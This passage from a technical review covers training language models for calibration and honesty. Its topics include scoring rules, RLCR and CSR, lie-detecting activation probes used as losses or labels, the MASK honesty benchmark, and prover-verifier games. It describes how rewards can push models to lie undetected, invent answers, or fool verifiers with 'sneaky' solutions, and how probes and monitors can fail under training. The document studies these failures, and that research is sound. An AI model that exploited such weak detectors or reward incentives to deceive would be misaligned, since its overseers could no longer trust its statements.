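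p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Changing the stated confidence q doesn't affect p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p. If the model is right 60% of the time, its average loss is therefore 0.24 when it states 0.6 and 0.40 when it states 1.0.

Small changes to the formula can destroy this property. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, a paper mainly about whether training a model to agree with users harms its calibration, sketches a penalty that uses the absolute error |q − a| instead of the square. Its average is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. For a model that is right 60% of the time, the two penalties compare as follows:

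| Stated confidence | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The average absolute error is a straight line as a function of q, so its minimum is at q = 1 if the model is right more than half the time and at q = 0 if it is right less than half the time. Sahoo intended the penalty to discourage inflated confidence, but it encourages inflated confidence in any answer that is more likely to be right than wrong. The mistake is easy to make because, on a single answer, both penalties are zero when the confidence matches the outcome. But the model has to state its confidence before the outcome is known, so only the average matters. Sahoo did not train a model with this penalty.

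### Adding the Brier score to the reward

A proper scoring rule is not a safe reward by itself. A model that gives a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier penalty of zero. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combine the Brier score with a reward for being right:

R = a − (q − a)²

They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If the model states its true probability p of being right, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability truthfully. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, while the deliberately wrong answer earns 0.

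The logarithmic score, which for stated confidence q is −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one, is also proper, but Damani and colleagues point out that it doesn't work here because it has no upper limit. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the stated confidence is 0.6, the average penalty is 0.67 and the average reward is 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would be better, since its reward is 0. This is true whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

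Giving the term too much weight can cause the same problem. RLCR gives the Brier score a weight of 1, the largest that is safe for every question. With a weight of 2, an answer with a 40% chance of being right would earn 0.40 − 0.48 = −0.08, so again the model would do better to be wrong on purpose. A developer who raised the weight to improve calibration could lose accuracy on the questions the model finds hardest.

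### What the calibration reward did to accuracy

Damani and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally a confidence between 0 and 1. They also tested the model on six other sets of questions covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

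| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other tasks, accuracy | Other tasks, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the correctness reward alone, the calibration error equals the share of wrong answers on HotpotQA and the other tasks, as expected if the model states nearly 100% confidence every time. The AUC of 0.50 means the model's confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones. The calibration error on HotpotQA still fell during this training because the model answered correctly more often. On the other tasks, accuracy barely changed and calibration got worse.

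RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 0.9 points and raised it by 2.3 points on the other tasks. In a second experiment, with 15,000 mathematics problems, accuracy was 72.7% with RLCR and 72.9% with the correctness reward, and calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. On tasks outside mathematics, RLCR was 1.6 points less accurate. These differences are small and mixed, so there is no clear sign that RLCR reduces capability. A version first trained on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis was even better calibrated, but its accuracy on other tasks fell to 43.8%, below the original model's 47.8%. Damani and colleagues suspect that this extra stage made the model forget some of its skills.

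The reward improved calibration more than the instruction to think about uncertainty did. When the team asked the model trained only for correctness to write the same analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its answers shrank from 249 tokens to 113.

A serious alternative to RLCR is a separate classifier, a second copy of the base model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right. Training the classifier doesn't change the first model, so it can't make that model worse. On mathematics, the classifier matched RLCR's calibration error and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. But it requires running two large models, and it was less well calibrated than RLCR on new tasks. RLCR's calibration error on new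 tasks was still large, at 0.21, and the RLCR-trained model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

### Rewarding agreement between answers

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, object that stated confidence is unstable. They trained a model with RLCR and sampled eight answers to one question. Three of the answers gave the same correct song title with different confidences. Their method, CSR, samples several answers and treats agreement between them as confidence, instead of asking the model to state one.

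In training, the model answers each question eight times, and another language model judges which answers are right and which pairs mean the same thing. The calibration reward for each answer is the share of the other seven that agree with it if it is right, or disagree with it if it is wrong. If training succeeds, right answers agree with each other and wrong ones differ, so a user can sample 16 answers and trust the model more when they agree.

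Used alone, this reward can make a model less accurate. Suppose one of the eight answers is right and the other seven are wrong in seven different ways. The right answer matches none of the others and gets 0, while every wrong answer gets 1. The training algorithm raises the probability of answers that score above their group's average, so it makes the only right answer less likely. Yu and colleagues prove this, and when they trained Llama-3.1-8B with the calibration reward alone, its accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 19% to about 3% within 2,000 examples.

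CSR therefore adds the calibration reward, with weight λ, to a reward of 1 for being right. In the example, the right answer now gets 1 and each wrong one gets λ, so the right answer gets the higher reward as long as λ is below 1. Yu and colleagues start λ at 0.8, when isolated right answers are common, and raise it to 1.2 by the end of training. λ passes 1 halfway through, so in the second half, wrong answers can again get a higher reward than the right one on any question that the model still rarely gets right.

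The evidence for the rising weight is weak. A constant weight of 1 gave almost the same calibration error (0.118) as the rising weight (0.115). The team compared the schedules by calibration error, which doesn't test whether a rising weight protects accuracy. On the larger Qwen3-14B, they had to lower the weight's range to 0.5–0.7 because the original weights reduced accuracy. The calibration error on HotpotQA was still 0.14, compared with 0.32 for the correctness reward, so the weight does not need to exceed 1 for the method to work.

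The table gives the results on HotpotQA for the three smaller models. Accuracy is low because the models had to answer without any of the supporting paragraphs.

| Model | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, CSR | Calibration error, correctness reward | Calibration error, CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% | 27.0% | 0.257 | 0.098 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.5% | 24.4% | 0.301 | 0.115 |
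| Mistral-7B | 30.7% | 29.8% | 0.253 | 0.097 |

CSR reduced accuracy on all three models. Llama lost the most, 3.8 points, or about a third of what it had gained from training for correctness. Averaged over HotpotQA and three other question sets, accuracy with CSR was within 2 points of accuracy with correctness training alone.

CSR also had lower average calibration errors than RLCR, but the comparison put RLCR at a disadvantage because it was trained with supporting paragraphs and tested without them. When every method received the paragraphs, RLCR's error on HotpotQA was 0.124 and CSR's was 0.059. But the untrained model's error was only 0.075, so CSR had little room to improve.

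A greater concern for honesty is that CSR may reward invented answers more than admissions of ignorance. The grader counts "I don't know" as wrong. If all eight answers say it, they presumably count as agreeing, so each would get a total reward of 0. Eight different invented answers would each get the full calibration reward. The results fit this incentive. On HotpotQA, the original Llama model declined to answer 12.6% of the time, the model trained for correctness 5.3%, and the CSR model 0.1%. Yu and colleagues say they do not claim that CSR improves spontaneous refusal. A user who reads only one answer gets no warning that it is a guess, though sampling many answers can reveal the model's uncertainty.

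### Training a model to match stated probabilities

Some researchers use "calibration" for a different skill. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) trains models to produce random numbers from a distribution named in the prompt. The prompt supplies the probabilities, so the model doesn't have to estimate how likely it is to be right.

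They compared two losses. The first uses KL divergence to match the model's next-token probabilities to the target. If each digit is a token and the target gives 10 a probability of 0.5, 12 a probability of 0.3 and 25 a probability of 0.2, the first digit should be 1 with probability 0.8. After a 1, the next digit should be 0 with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The second loss is ordinary cross-entropy on numbers drawn at random from the target. Cross-entropy is the logarithmic scoring rule applied to tokens, so with enough samples it is minimised by the same probabilities. The cross-entropy loss needed about ten times as many training steps as the KL loss.

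The team trained 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. On types of distribution absent from the training data, both losses typically cut the sampling error to between a quarter and a half of its original value. The skill also carried over to ordinary requests. When asked for a random day of the week, Qwen3-14B chose Wednesday 80% of the time before training. After training, it gave its most common answer about 40% of the time.

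The effects on other abilities were mixed. The table gives estimated scores averaged over the 12 models, based on 100 questions per test.

| Test | Before training | KL loss | Cross-entropy on samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, strict marking | 0.494 | 0.321 | 0.414 |
| School mathematics, flexible marking | 0.645 | 0.529 | 0.551 |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 0.538 | 0.582 | 0.576 |
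| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.498 | 0.503 | 0.495 |

Most models predicted ordinary text as well as before or better, so checking the language-modelling loss would not have revealed the damage to their mathematical ability. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning made the models reason less. If so, the harm came from the form of the training examples, not the probability targets, and mixing in examples with longer reasoning might prevent it. The TruthfulQA score did not change, so a model can become much better at producing requested probabilities without becoming more truthful.

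### The need for an answer key

RLCR and CSR both compare the model's answers with a list of correct ones. Such lists exist for trivia, mathematics and other questions with short, checkable answers, but not for most of what people ask a model to write, or for questions about the model itself, such as why it recommended a product. When there is no list, Sahoo suggests estimating correctness from how well the model's own answers agree with each other, but a model that keeps repeating the same falsehood would then get a high score.

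Even with an answer key, the reward depends on what is true, not on what the model represents as true. In the laptop example, RLCR's reward for the honest mistake of 8 hours with 60% confidence is 0 − 0.36 = −0.36, while the dishonest script of 10 hours with 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. An error in the key would also reward a model for contradicting something it correctly represents as true. When the key is right and the model is well informed, saying what it represents as true is usually the best way to earn the reward, so training for correct answers can indirectly encourage honesty. To test for honesty, researchers have to compare a model's statements with its own beliefs, as the MASK benchmark is designed to do.

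## Honesty terms on internal activations

A model's activations might indicate whether it believes what it says, which can't be determined from a list of correct answers. If a probe can predict from the activations whether a text is honest, its score can be used as a loss term, as part of the reward, or to help label training data. All three uses depend on what the probe has learned to detect.

### What a lie-detecting probe measures

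A transformer passes a vector of numbers from layer to layer for each token, and every layer adds to it. A linear probe takes this vector, h, and computes a score:

z = w · h + b

Researchers fit w and b to examples labelled honest or dishonest, so that dishonest text gets a positive score. They usually report the AUC (or AUROC), which here is the probability that a random dishonest text scores higher than a random honest one.

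A probe meant to detect truth can learn the wrong property if all its training examples come from a model that is answering truthfully. In those examples, the true statements are also the ones the model is about to make, so a probe that detects either property fits equally well. The two properties differ only when the model lies. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports tests in which probes fitted without deceptive examples had an AUC near 0, while probes fitted on both truthful and deceptive examples had an AUC of 1. An AUC near 0 means that the probe gets almost every comparison backwards. An auditor who noticed this could reverse the sign, but a loss term built on such a probe would reward lying.

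### Loss, reward or label

Suppose w = (0.6, −0.8), b = 0 and h = (2, 0.5), so z = 0.8. If the score is part of the loss, its gradient passes through the probe into the model. The gradient of z with respect to h is w, so the score falls fastest when h moves in the direction of −w. Moving h half a unit in that direction, to (1.7, 0.9), lowers z to 0.3.

If the score is part of a reward, the program uses only the number 0.8. It makes answers with high scores less likely and answers with low scores more likely, but no gradient passes through the probe. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Nanda, 2026) lists both methods and adds that developers could regularly retrain the probe in either case. A reply to the post points out that the reward method resembles ordinary practice, because many reward models are language models with a linear layer on their last activations,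 which is in effect a probe.

A developer can also use the probe before training starts, to decide which of two answers to label as preferred. A common way to train on such labels is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

−log σ(β [log r(preferred) − log r(rejected)])

Here r is an answer's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under a reference model, σ converts any number to a probability, and β controls how far the model may drift from the reference. With β = 0.1, doubling the preferred answer's probability and halving the rejected one's lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.63.

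Any of these methods can improve the probe score without improving the model's behaviour, so some safety researchers want to use probes only for audits.

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used the same kind of probe in a loss term and to label training data. They chose toxic language because it is easy to check from the text alone, and describe the work as a proof of concept for properties such as honesty. Fine-tuning Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, on toxic comments raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%. Adding the probe's score to the loss limited the rise to 35%. In a separate experiment, they used a probe to pick the least and most toxic of five replies to each prompt, and DPO on these pairs lowered the share from 23% to 14%. Labels from an ordinary text classifier lowered it to 11%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was about 37 with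 either kind of label, so the probe's labels did no more damage to general ability than the classifier's.

The labels look far more effective than the loss term, but only the loss term had to counteract toxic training text. Wehner and Fritz also used one random seed and 100 test prompts, so the difference between 38% and 35% is three replies.

### A hinge loss with updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) applies a probe loss to honesty itself. Researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen trained Qwen3-14B, an Alibaba model that reasons before it answers, to minimise

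L = L_probe + β L_KL

L_probe = average over tokens of Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ)

where zₖ is the score from probe k. The objective has no ordinary task loss. A KL anchor to the original model, with a weight of 16 and computed on everyday instructions, protects the model's abilities. The anchor does not cover the prompts that the probes score, so the model has more freedom to change its answers there.

The function max(0, 1 + z) is a hinge loss. With one probe, a token that scores 0.4 adds 1.4 to the sum, and one that scores −0.6 adds 0.4, even though the probe already classifies it as honest. The 1 is a margin, so a token must be clearly on the honest side to avoid a penalty. Below −1 the loss and its slope are zero, so the loss no longer lowers the score. A cross-entropy loss would keep lowering it, though more and more weakly.

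The team used either 1 or 16 probes per layer. With 16, a token counts as dishonest if any probe gives it a positive score. During fitting, all 16 probes have to give honest tokens a negative score, but only the probe assigned to a dishonest token has to give it a positive score, so different probes can detect different kinds of lie. Some versions first pass the activations through a ReLU layer, which allows a curved boundary between honest and dishonest text.

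At each training step, Qwen answers 16 prompts from a set built around instructions to deceive, half from the honest class and half from the dishonest class. The program scores the answers at 16 layers and updates a small set of added weights. The run lasts 30 steps, so the model learns from only 480 of its own answers.

A frozen probe keeps its original w and b throughout, so it can become a poor guide to what the model is doing as training changes the model's activations. The team therefore refitted the probes after every training step, starting from their current values. A single probe got 2,000 more fitting steps each time, and a set of 16 got 500. The refit runs the original labelled texts through the current model, so no new answers need labelling. The probe can therefore follow changes in how the model represents the old examples of lying, but it gets no new examples.

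The researchers consider this updating essential, but their evidence comes from parallel experiments on harmful requests. All their honesty results use updated probes, so it is unknown how well a frozen probe would work for honesty in this set-up.

### Honesty under pressure

The team tested for lies using the benchmark described in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). MASK first pressures a model to misstate a fact, for example by making it a public relations assistant for an organisation accused of wrongdoing. It then prompts the model neutrally about the same fact several times to establish what the model believes. A judge model extracts the position in each answer, and a program compares the positions.

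This comparison measures honesty separately from knowledge. Among 27 models in early 2025, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest (rank correlations with compute of 0.87 and −0.60, respectively).

The table gives the honesty scores of Qwen3-14B on 100 MASK prompts, by type of situation.

| Situation | Original | One linear probe | 16 non-linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
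| Continuing a text | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Doubling down on a falsehood | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Known facts | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Facts supplied in the prompt | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Statistics | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Overall | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

Training with a set of 16 linear probes gave the best overall score, 0.75. The training prompts came from a different dataset than the test prompts, so the score does not just reflect memorization of the test. In one example, a user demands an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original model's response includes made-up whistleblowers and suppressed records, although the model answers correctly when asked directly whether the animal was real. The model trained with 16 probes responds that the claim is false.

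The true gains are probably smaller than these. The team evaluated the model after every step and reported the highest MASK score among the steps where the model kept at least 95% of its general ability. A score based on 100 prompts has a standard error of about 0.05. If 30 versions of a model all had a true score of 0.60 and independent errors, the best of them would typically score about 0.70. The exaggeration here should be smaller, because every version answered the same prompts and the errors are therefore not independent. It is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 0.47 to 0.75, but it makes the ranking of the probe designs unreliable. Choosing the step with a separate set of prompts would have avoided the problem.

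The score also counts evasive answers as not lying. In Ren and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of prompts, for a score of 0.73, but no model was openly honest on more than 46%. At least 0.27 of Claude's score therefore came from evasions, refusals and questions on which it had no consistent belief. The Qwen researchers say their model's answers stayed coherent and relevant, and that it challenged false premises or admitted what the original model had concealed. They support this with examples but don't report separate counts of honest and evasive answers.

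They measured capability as the average of three benchmarks, and the chosen models stayed close to the original. But one benchmark had only 285 questions and the others had 100 each, so a loss of a point or two could easily go unnoticed. The honesty experiments also lack a comparison with simpler training on the same labelled examples, such as DPO, so they don't show that using activations was better than using text.

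### Whether new probes still work

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that linear probes fitted from scratch after training had an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 on text like that used to fit the original probes, compared with 0.99 before training. On a separate set of deceptive texts from a game, the AUC was 0.99 to 1.00. Nanda had guessed that repeatedly refitting a probe would make a property harder to detect, but it did not in this short run. The researchers leave open what stronger optimisation would do.

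On MASK answers, new probes had an AUC of 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards. Training did little damage, but the probes detected this kind of lie poorly even before it. They rank more than a quarter of pairs of honest and dishonest answers wrongly, which is too many for a reliable audit. Honesty on MASK improved despite this, perhaps because the model learned a general habit of not going along with falsehoods.

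A probe loss penalises certain activations without specifying what a good answer looks like. In the team's experiments on harmful requests, a large share of the answers were disrupted text, such as endless repetition or nearly empty replies. They did not see this in the honesty runs. A developer who tracked only the probe loss would not notice the disrupted text, so someone has to read the answers as well.

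### Lie detectors as labelling aids

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies a situation in which lying can be rewarded. A developer has cheap reviewers, who prefer a lie if they don't recognise it, and expensive reviewers, who always recognise one. The developer uses a lie detector to choose which answers go to the expensive reviewers.

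Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. They fitted a linear probe to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. They scored a truthful answer 1, a lie the probe detected −1, and a lie it missed 2.

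The program then drew the preferred answer at random, with probabilities that depend on these values:

P(prefer a to b) = e^(value of a) / (e^(value of a) + e^(value of b))

By this formula, a missed lie beats the truth 73% of the time and a caught lie beats it 12% of the time, although the paper gives 5% for caught lies.

If the detector catches a share t of the lies, an average lie is worth 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t, which is less than the truth's value of 1 whenever t is above one-third. The results differed from this calculation, which suggests that even a mediocre detector should make honesty the better policy.

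| Training method | Lies caught in labelling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

For comparison, 22% of the original Llama's answers were lies. GPT-4o labeled the answers, and its labels matched those of human judges 91% of the time, so the difference between 8% and 15% is less certain than it looks.

GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to each question, a reward model trained on the labels scores them, and training reinforces the highest-scoring ones. Its results therefore depend on the best-scoring answers it can find, not on the value of an average lie. DPO is an off-policy method, so it learns only from answers already in the dataset. Across the realistic range of detectors, models trained with DPO lied less than 25% of the time, and the rate rose gradually as the detector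 got worse. With GRPO, the rate jumped to over 85% once the detector caught fewer than about three-quarters of the lies. A more accurate reward model made GRPO's results worse, because honesty then required a better detector.

The KL anchor mattered most with a mediocre detector. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, raising the anchor's weight in GRPO brought the rate of lying close to zero, while weights below 0.05 led to undetected lies about 90% of the time. With a detector that caught about 90%, the weight made much less difference, and with DPO it made no significant difference. The anchor helped because the reference model seldom lied. An anchor to a dishonest model would presumably preserve its lies. Cundy and Gleave warn that developers of large reasoning models use increasingly weak anchors, so those models may lack this protection.

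They recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies. At that level, their detector wrongly flagged about 1% of truthful answers. Catching more than 99% of lies would have meant wrongly flagging over 10% of truthful answers. These rates are for text from the same dataset they used to fit the detector, and a detector would probably do worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie.

The scheme also needs a lot of expensive review. Their example has 120,000 answers, half of them lies, and a detector that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of truthful answers. Fitting the detector takes 6,000 expensive labels and checking the flagged answers takes 48,600, for a total of 54,600. Checking that many answers at random would catch about 46% of the lies, and a lie would then be worth 0.64 on average, already less than a truthful answer.

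The detector is more useful when lies are rarer. If one answer in ten were a lie, the same formula would give about 40,700 expensive labels. Applied to randomly chosen answers, they would catch 34% of lies, and a lie would be worth 0.98, almost as much as the truth. With the detector, a lie would be worth −0.4.

Cundy and Gleave also tried penalising every flagged answer without any review, which would avoid the 48,600 checks. Early results were similar when the detector caught 50% to 90% of lies. Above 90%, lying increased again in some runs, possibly because the detector was flagging truthful answers more often.

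These results all come from one artificial dataset, whose labels depend only on whether an answer is a lie and whether the detector catches it. The dataset doesn't measure how useful an answer is, so the experiments can't show how much capability the honest models lost.

### A penalty for sycophancy

An earlier experiment used a probe to adjust a reward. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, wanted to stop models from telling users what they want to hear. They replaced the ordinary reward R with

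R − λS

where S is a probe's sycophancy score. The probe takes its input from the activations of the reward model, not those of the model that writes the answers.

Papadatos and Freedman fitted the probe with about 400 examples. A probe fitted only on questions of opinion classified all agreement as sycophantic, even agreement that the Earth is round. They therefore added questions with right answers, and labelled agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong.

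They chose λ without a sweep. A language model wrote 32 comments on each poem in a set, and they measured how much R and S varied among the comments on the same poem. They then set λ so that the penalty varied 0.75 times as much as the reward. If R has a standard deviation of 2 and S has one of 4, λ is 0.75 × 2/4 = 0.375. This puts the two quantities on a common scale, but choosing 0.75 is still a judgement about how much sycophancy matters.

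The test compared a model's comments on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. A neutral model would be equally positive about both. One existing model was more positive than its own neutral comment 70% of the time when the user said they liked the poem, and 7% of the time when they said they disliked it. The researchers sampled up to 32 comments and kept the one with the highest reward. This widened the gap under the ordinary reward and narrowed it under the penalised reward. With another reward model, the ordinary reward already narrowed the gap, and the penalty narrowed it further.

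Choosing among finished answers is a much weaker test of the penalty than reinforcement learning, because the model never changes. The penalty favoured less sycophantic comments, but the experiment did not test what a model would learn from it. Papadatos and Freedman also did not measure whether the selected comments were otherwise as good, so it is unknown whether the penalty reduces capability.

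### Features as rewards

Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) used probe scores for reinforcement learning in *Features as Rewards*. They wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims in long answers. Checking such claims normally takes a strong model with web search. The team had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro do these checks on a sample of answers, then trained probes to predict the results.

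One probe finds the factual claims in an answer and another estimates whether each is false. When a claim looks false, the model must keep, retract or correct it. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections. The reward multiplies the retraction or correction score by ratings for clarity and relevance, so an unreadable correction gets a low reward even if its probe score is high. Retracting is easier than correcting, so the team used a Lagrange multiplier, as in constrained training, to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions at 60 to 40.

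The reward probes run on a frozen copy of the original model as it processes text written by the model being trained. Changes in that model's own activations can therefore affect its reward only by changing the text.

The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but most of this did not come from the training objective alone:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
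|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims unprompted | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer reduce errors later in it | 35 |
| The corrections and retractions themselves | 13 |

The full system also writes 32 versions of each correction and uses the probes to choose one. The untrained model already achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same monitor and inserted corrections. A developer who trains the model and then uses it without the monitor should expect a 10% reduction.

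The monitor found 56% of the false claims. The model corrected 22% of those, retracted 36% and handled 42% badly, so it corrected or retracted about a third of all its false claims. The trained model averaged 63.4 factual claims per answer without the monitor and 59.1 with corrections inserted, compared with 63.6 for the original, so it did not get its results by saying less.

Scores on nine of ten capability benchmarks changed by at most one point. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Prasad and colleagues describe the two models as similar on all the benchmarks, but a two-point drop is unlikely to be chance on the full MMLU test, which has about 14,000 questions. Learning to assign less confidence to its claims might lower a model's score on a knowledge test, though the team did not investigate this.

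The main advantage is lower cost. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, while using Gemini with web search would have cost an estimated $344,064, or 90 times as much. A developer must still pay for the verdicts used to train the probes and for running the probes whenever the monitor is in use.

This reward, like one based on an answer key, is closer to rewarding correctness than honesty, because the probes learn from Gemini's judgments of factual accuracy. Retractions come closer to honesty because they require the model to admit that it is unsure, but the team did not test whether the trained model would contradict its own beliefs under pressure.

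## Trade-offs between the added properties

Most experiments described so far added one property at a time. A developer who wants a model to be sparse, interpretable and honest has to train for all three, and the combined loss terms can do harm even if each is harmless alone.

### How harmless terms interfere

Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and a task loss of (u + v − 1)². Any two weights that add up to 1 solve the task perfectly. A penalty of u² does no harm, because training can set u = 0 and v = 1. A penalty of v² does no harm either, because u = 1 and v = 0 works just as well. With both penalties, the objective is

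(u + v − 1)² + u² + v²

and its minimum is at u = v = 1/3. The weights now add up to only 2/3, so the task loss is 0.11. The gradients of the two penalties are at right angles, so a test for gradient conflict between them would find nothing. They interfere only because the task needs at least one of the weights to be large. A third weight that neither term penalises would bring the task loss back to zero, so a model with spare capacity may suffer less from the same pair of terms.

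The loss terms also share a fixed compute budget. Some need extra passes through the model, and developers must choose between training a larger model and using more training text. These two options can favour different properties.

Finally, two proxies can reward opposite changes even if the properties are compatible. For example, people want a model's reasoning to be both short and complete. But a length penalty rewards leaving steps out, and a reward for reasoning that a weaker model can follow favours writing them all down.

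### Routing losses that help only in company

Lin (2026), in *Revisiting Auxiliary Losses for Conditional Depth Routing*, measured interference between auxiliary loss terms in a language model with 157.5 million parameters. In each of the last four layers, a gate sends half the tokens through the full feed-forward network and the rest through one that uses much less compute. Lin trained only the gates and these low-compute networks, about 0.8 million parameters in total.

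A gate's choice affects the next-token loss only through the layers that follow, so the gradient it gets is weak. Lin tested three terms meant to give it more direct guidance:

- The utility term trains the gate's score for a token to match an estimate of how much the full network would lower the loss on that token and the next seven.
- The ranking term trains the gate to put tokens in the same order as these estimates.
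- The prediction term is for a more elaborate gate, which predicts a summary of what each network would produce before it scores the token. The term rewards accurate predictions.

The table gives the lowest validation loss, averaged over three runs.

| Gate | With utility and ranking terms | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 5.0636 | 5.0589 |
| Elaborate, with prediction term | 5.0614 | 5.0597 |
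| Elaborate, without prediction term | 5.0735 | Not tested |

The elaborate gate beat the simple one by 0.0022 with the utility and ranking terms, but did worse by 0.0008 without them. The best model used the simple gate and none of the three terms. However, removing the prediction term from the full set gave the worst result in the table, so a developer who tested only that change would have concluded that the term was essential.

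Lin mainly suspects the utility estimate, which assumes that every later layer uses its full network for every token. In practice, half the tokens get the smaller network in each of those layers, so the later layers correct less of the error introduced by an earlier smaller network. The estimate therefore understates the value of the full network. Lin also accepts that the utility term's weight of 1 may have been too high, and did not try other weights.

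Gradient clipping, which capped the length of each gradient at 1, may also have contributed. For the simple gate, the average length before clipping was 83 with the utility and ranking terms and 0.5 without them. Clipping a gradient from 83 to 1 also shrinks the next-token loss's contribution by a factor of 83. AdamW partly compensates for changes in scale, so it is unclear how much this mattered.

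Removing the two terms also cut a run with the elaborate gate from 2.87 hours to 1.75. The differences in loss are tiny, though. Except in the run without the prediction term, they are all below 0.005, the rough threshold Lin had chosen beforehand for comparing final losses, but they were in the same direction in all three runs. This is decent evidence that one term can reverse the apparent value of another, but the model was small and mostly frozen, so the result is little evidence on whether utility terms are harmful in general.

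### Legibility and accuracy

Reasoning is legible if a reader can easily check it. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) trained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems. When the models were rewarded only for correct answers, their accuracy rose, but their solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

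The team then tried a game between two models. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is right. A much larger prover writes solutions in one of two roles, set by its prompt. It is rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong solutions in the sneaky role. Each round trains a new verifier on solutions from earlier provers, so the verifier becomes harder to fool.

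By the end of training, people could judge the helpful solutions just as well as those from before training, and the model was more accurate than when it started. But it was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the figures as about 60% and 80%. Researchers call this shortfall the legibility tax. Some of it may arise because the helpful and sneaky provers are the same model. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest the shared weights may be the cause.

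Kim and Lee avoided the shortfall by splitting the work between two models. They trained a solver only for correct answers and froze it, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for the verifier. The translator must keep the solver's answer, and it is rewarded for being convincing only if that answer is right. On 1,024 test problems, the solver alone scored 57.0%, the solver with the translator 56.9%, and a model trained with the ordinary game 22.3%.

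That last figure probably overstates the tax. The model in the ordinary game had to write its proof without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may have lowered its accuracy. They did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. A translation can also be a good argument for an answer without describing how the solver reached it.

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, tried to make reasoning faithful, meaning it reflects how a model reached its answer. They cut each of Qwen3-14B's chains of reasoning at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and had three listener models continue from each cut. The matching reward counts how many of the nine continuations reach Qwen's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

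To test faithfulness, they added a hint to each question, in the form of an answer suggested by the user. When the hint changed Qwen's answer, they checked whether its explanation mentioned the hint. The table gives averages over four sets of reasoning problems. Another language model scored legibility.

| Training | Accuracy | Admits using the hint | Legibility |
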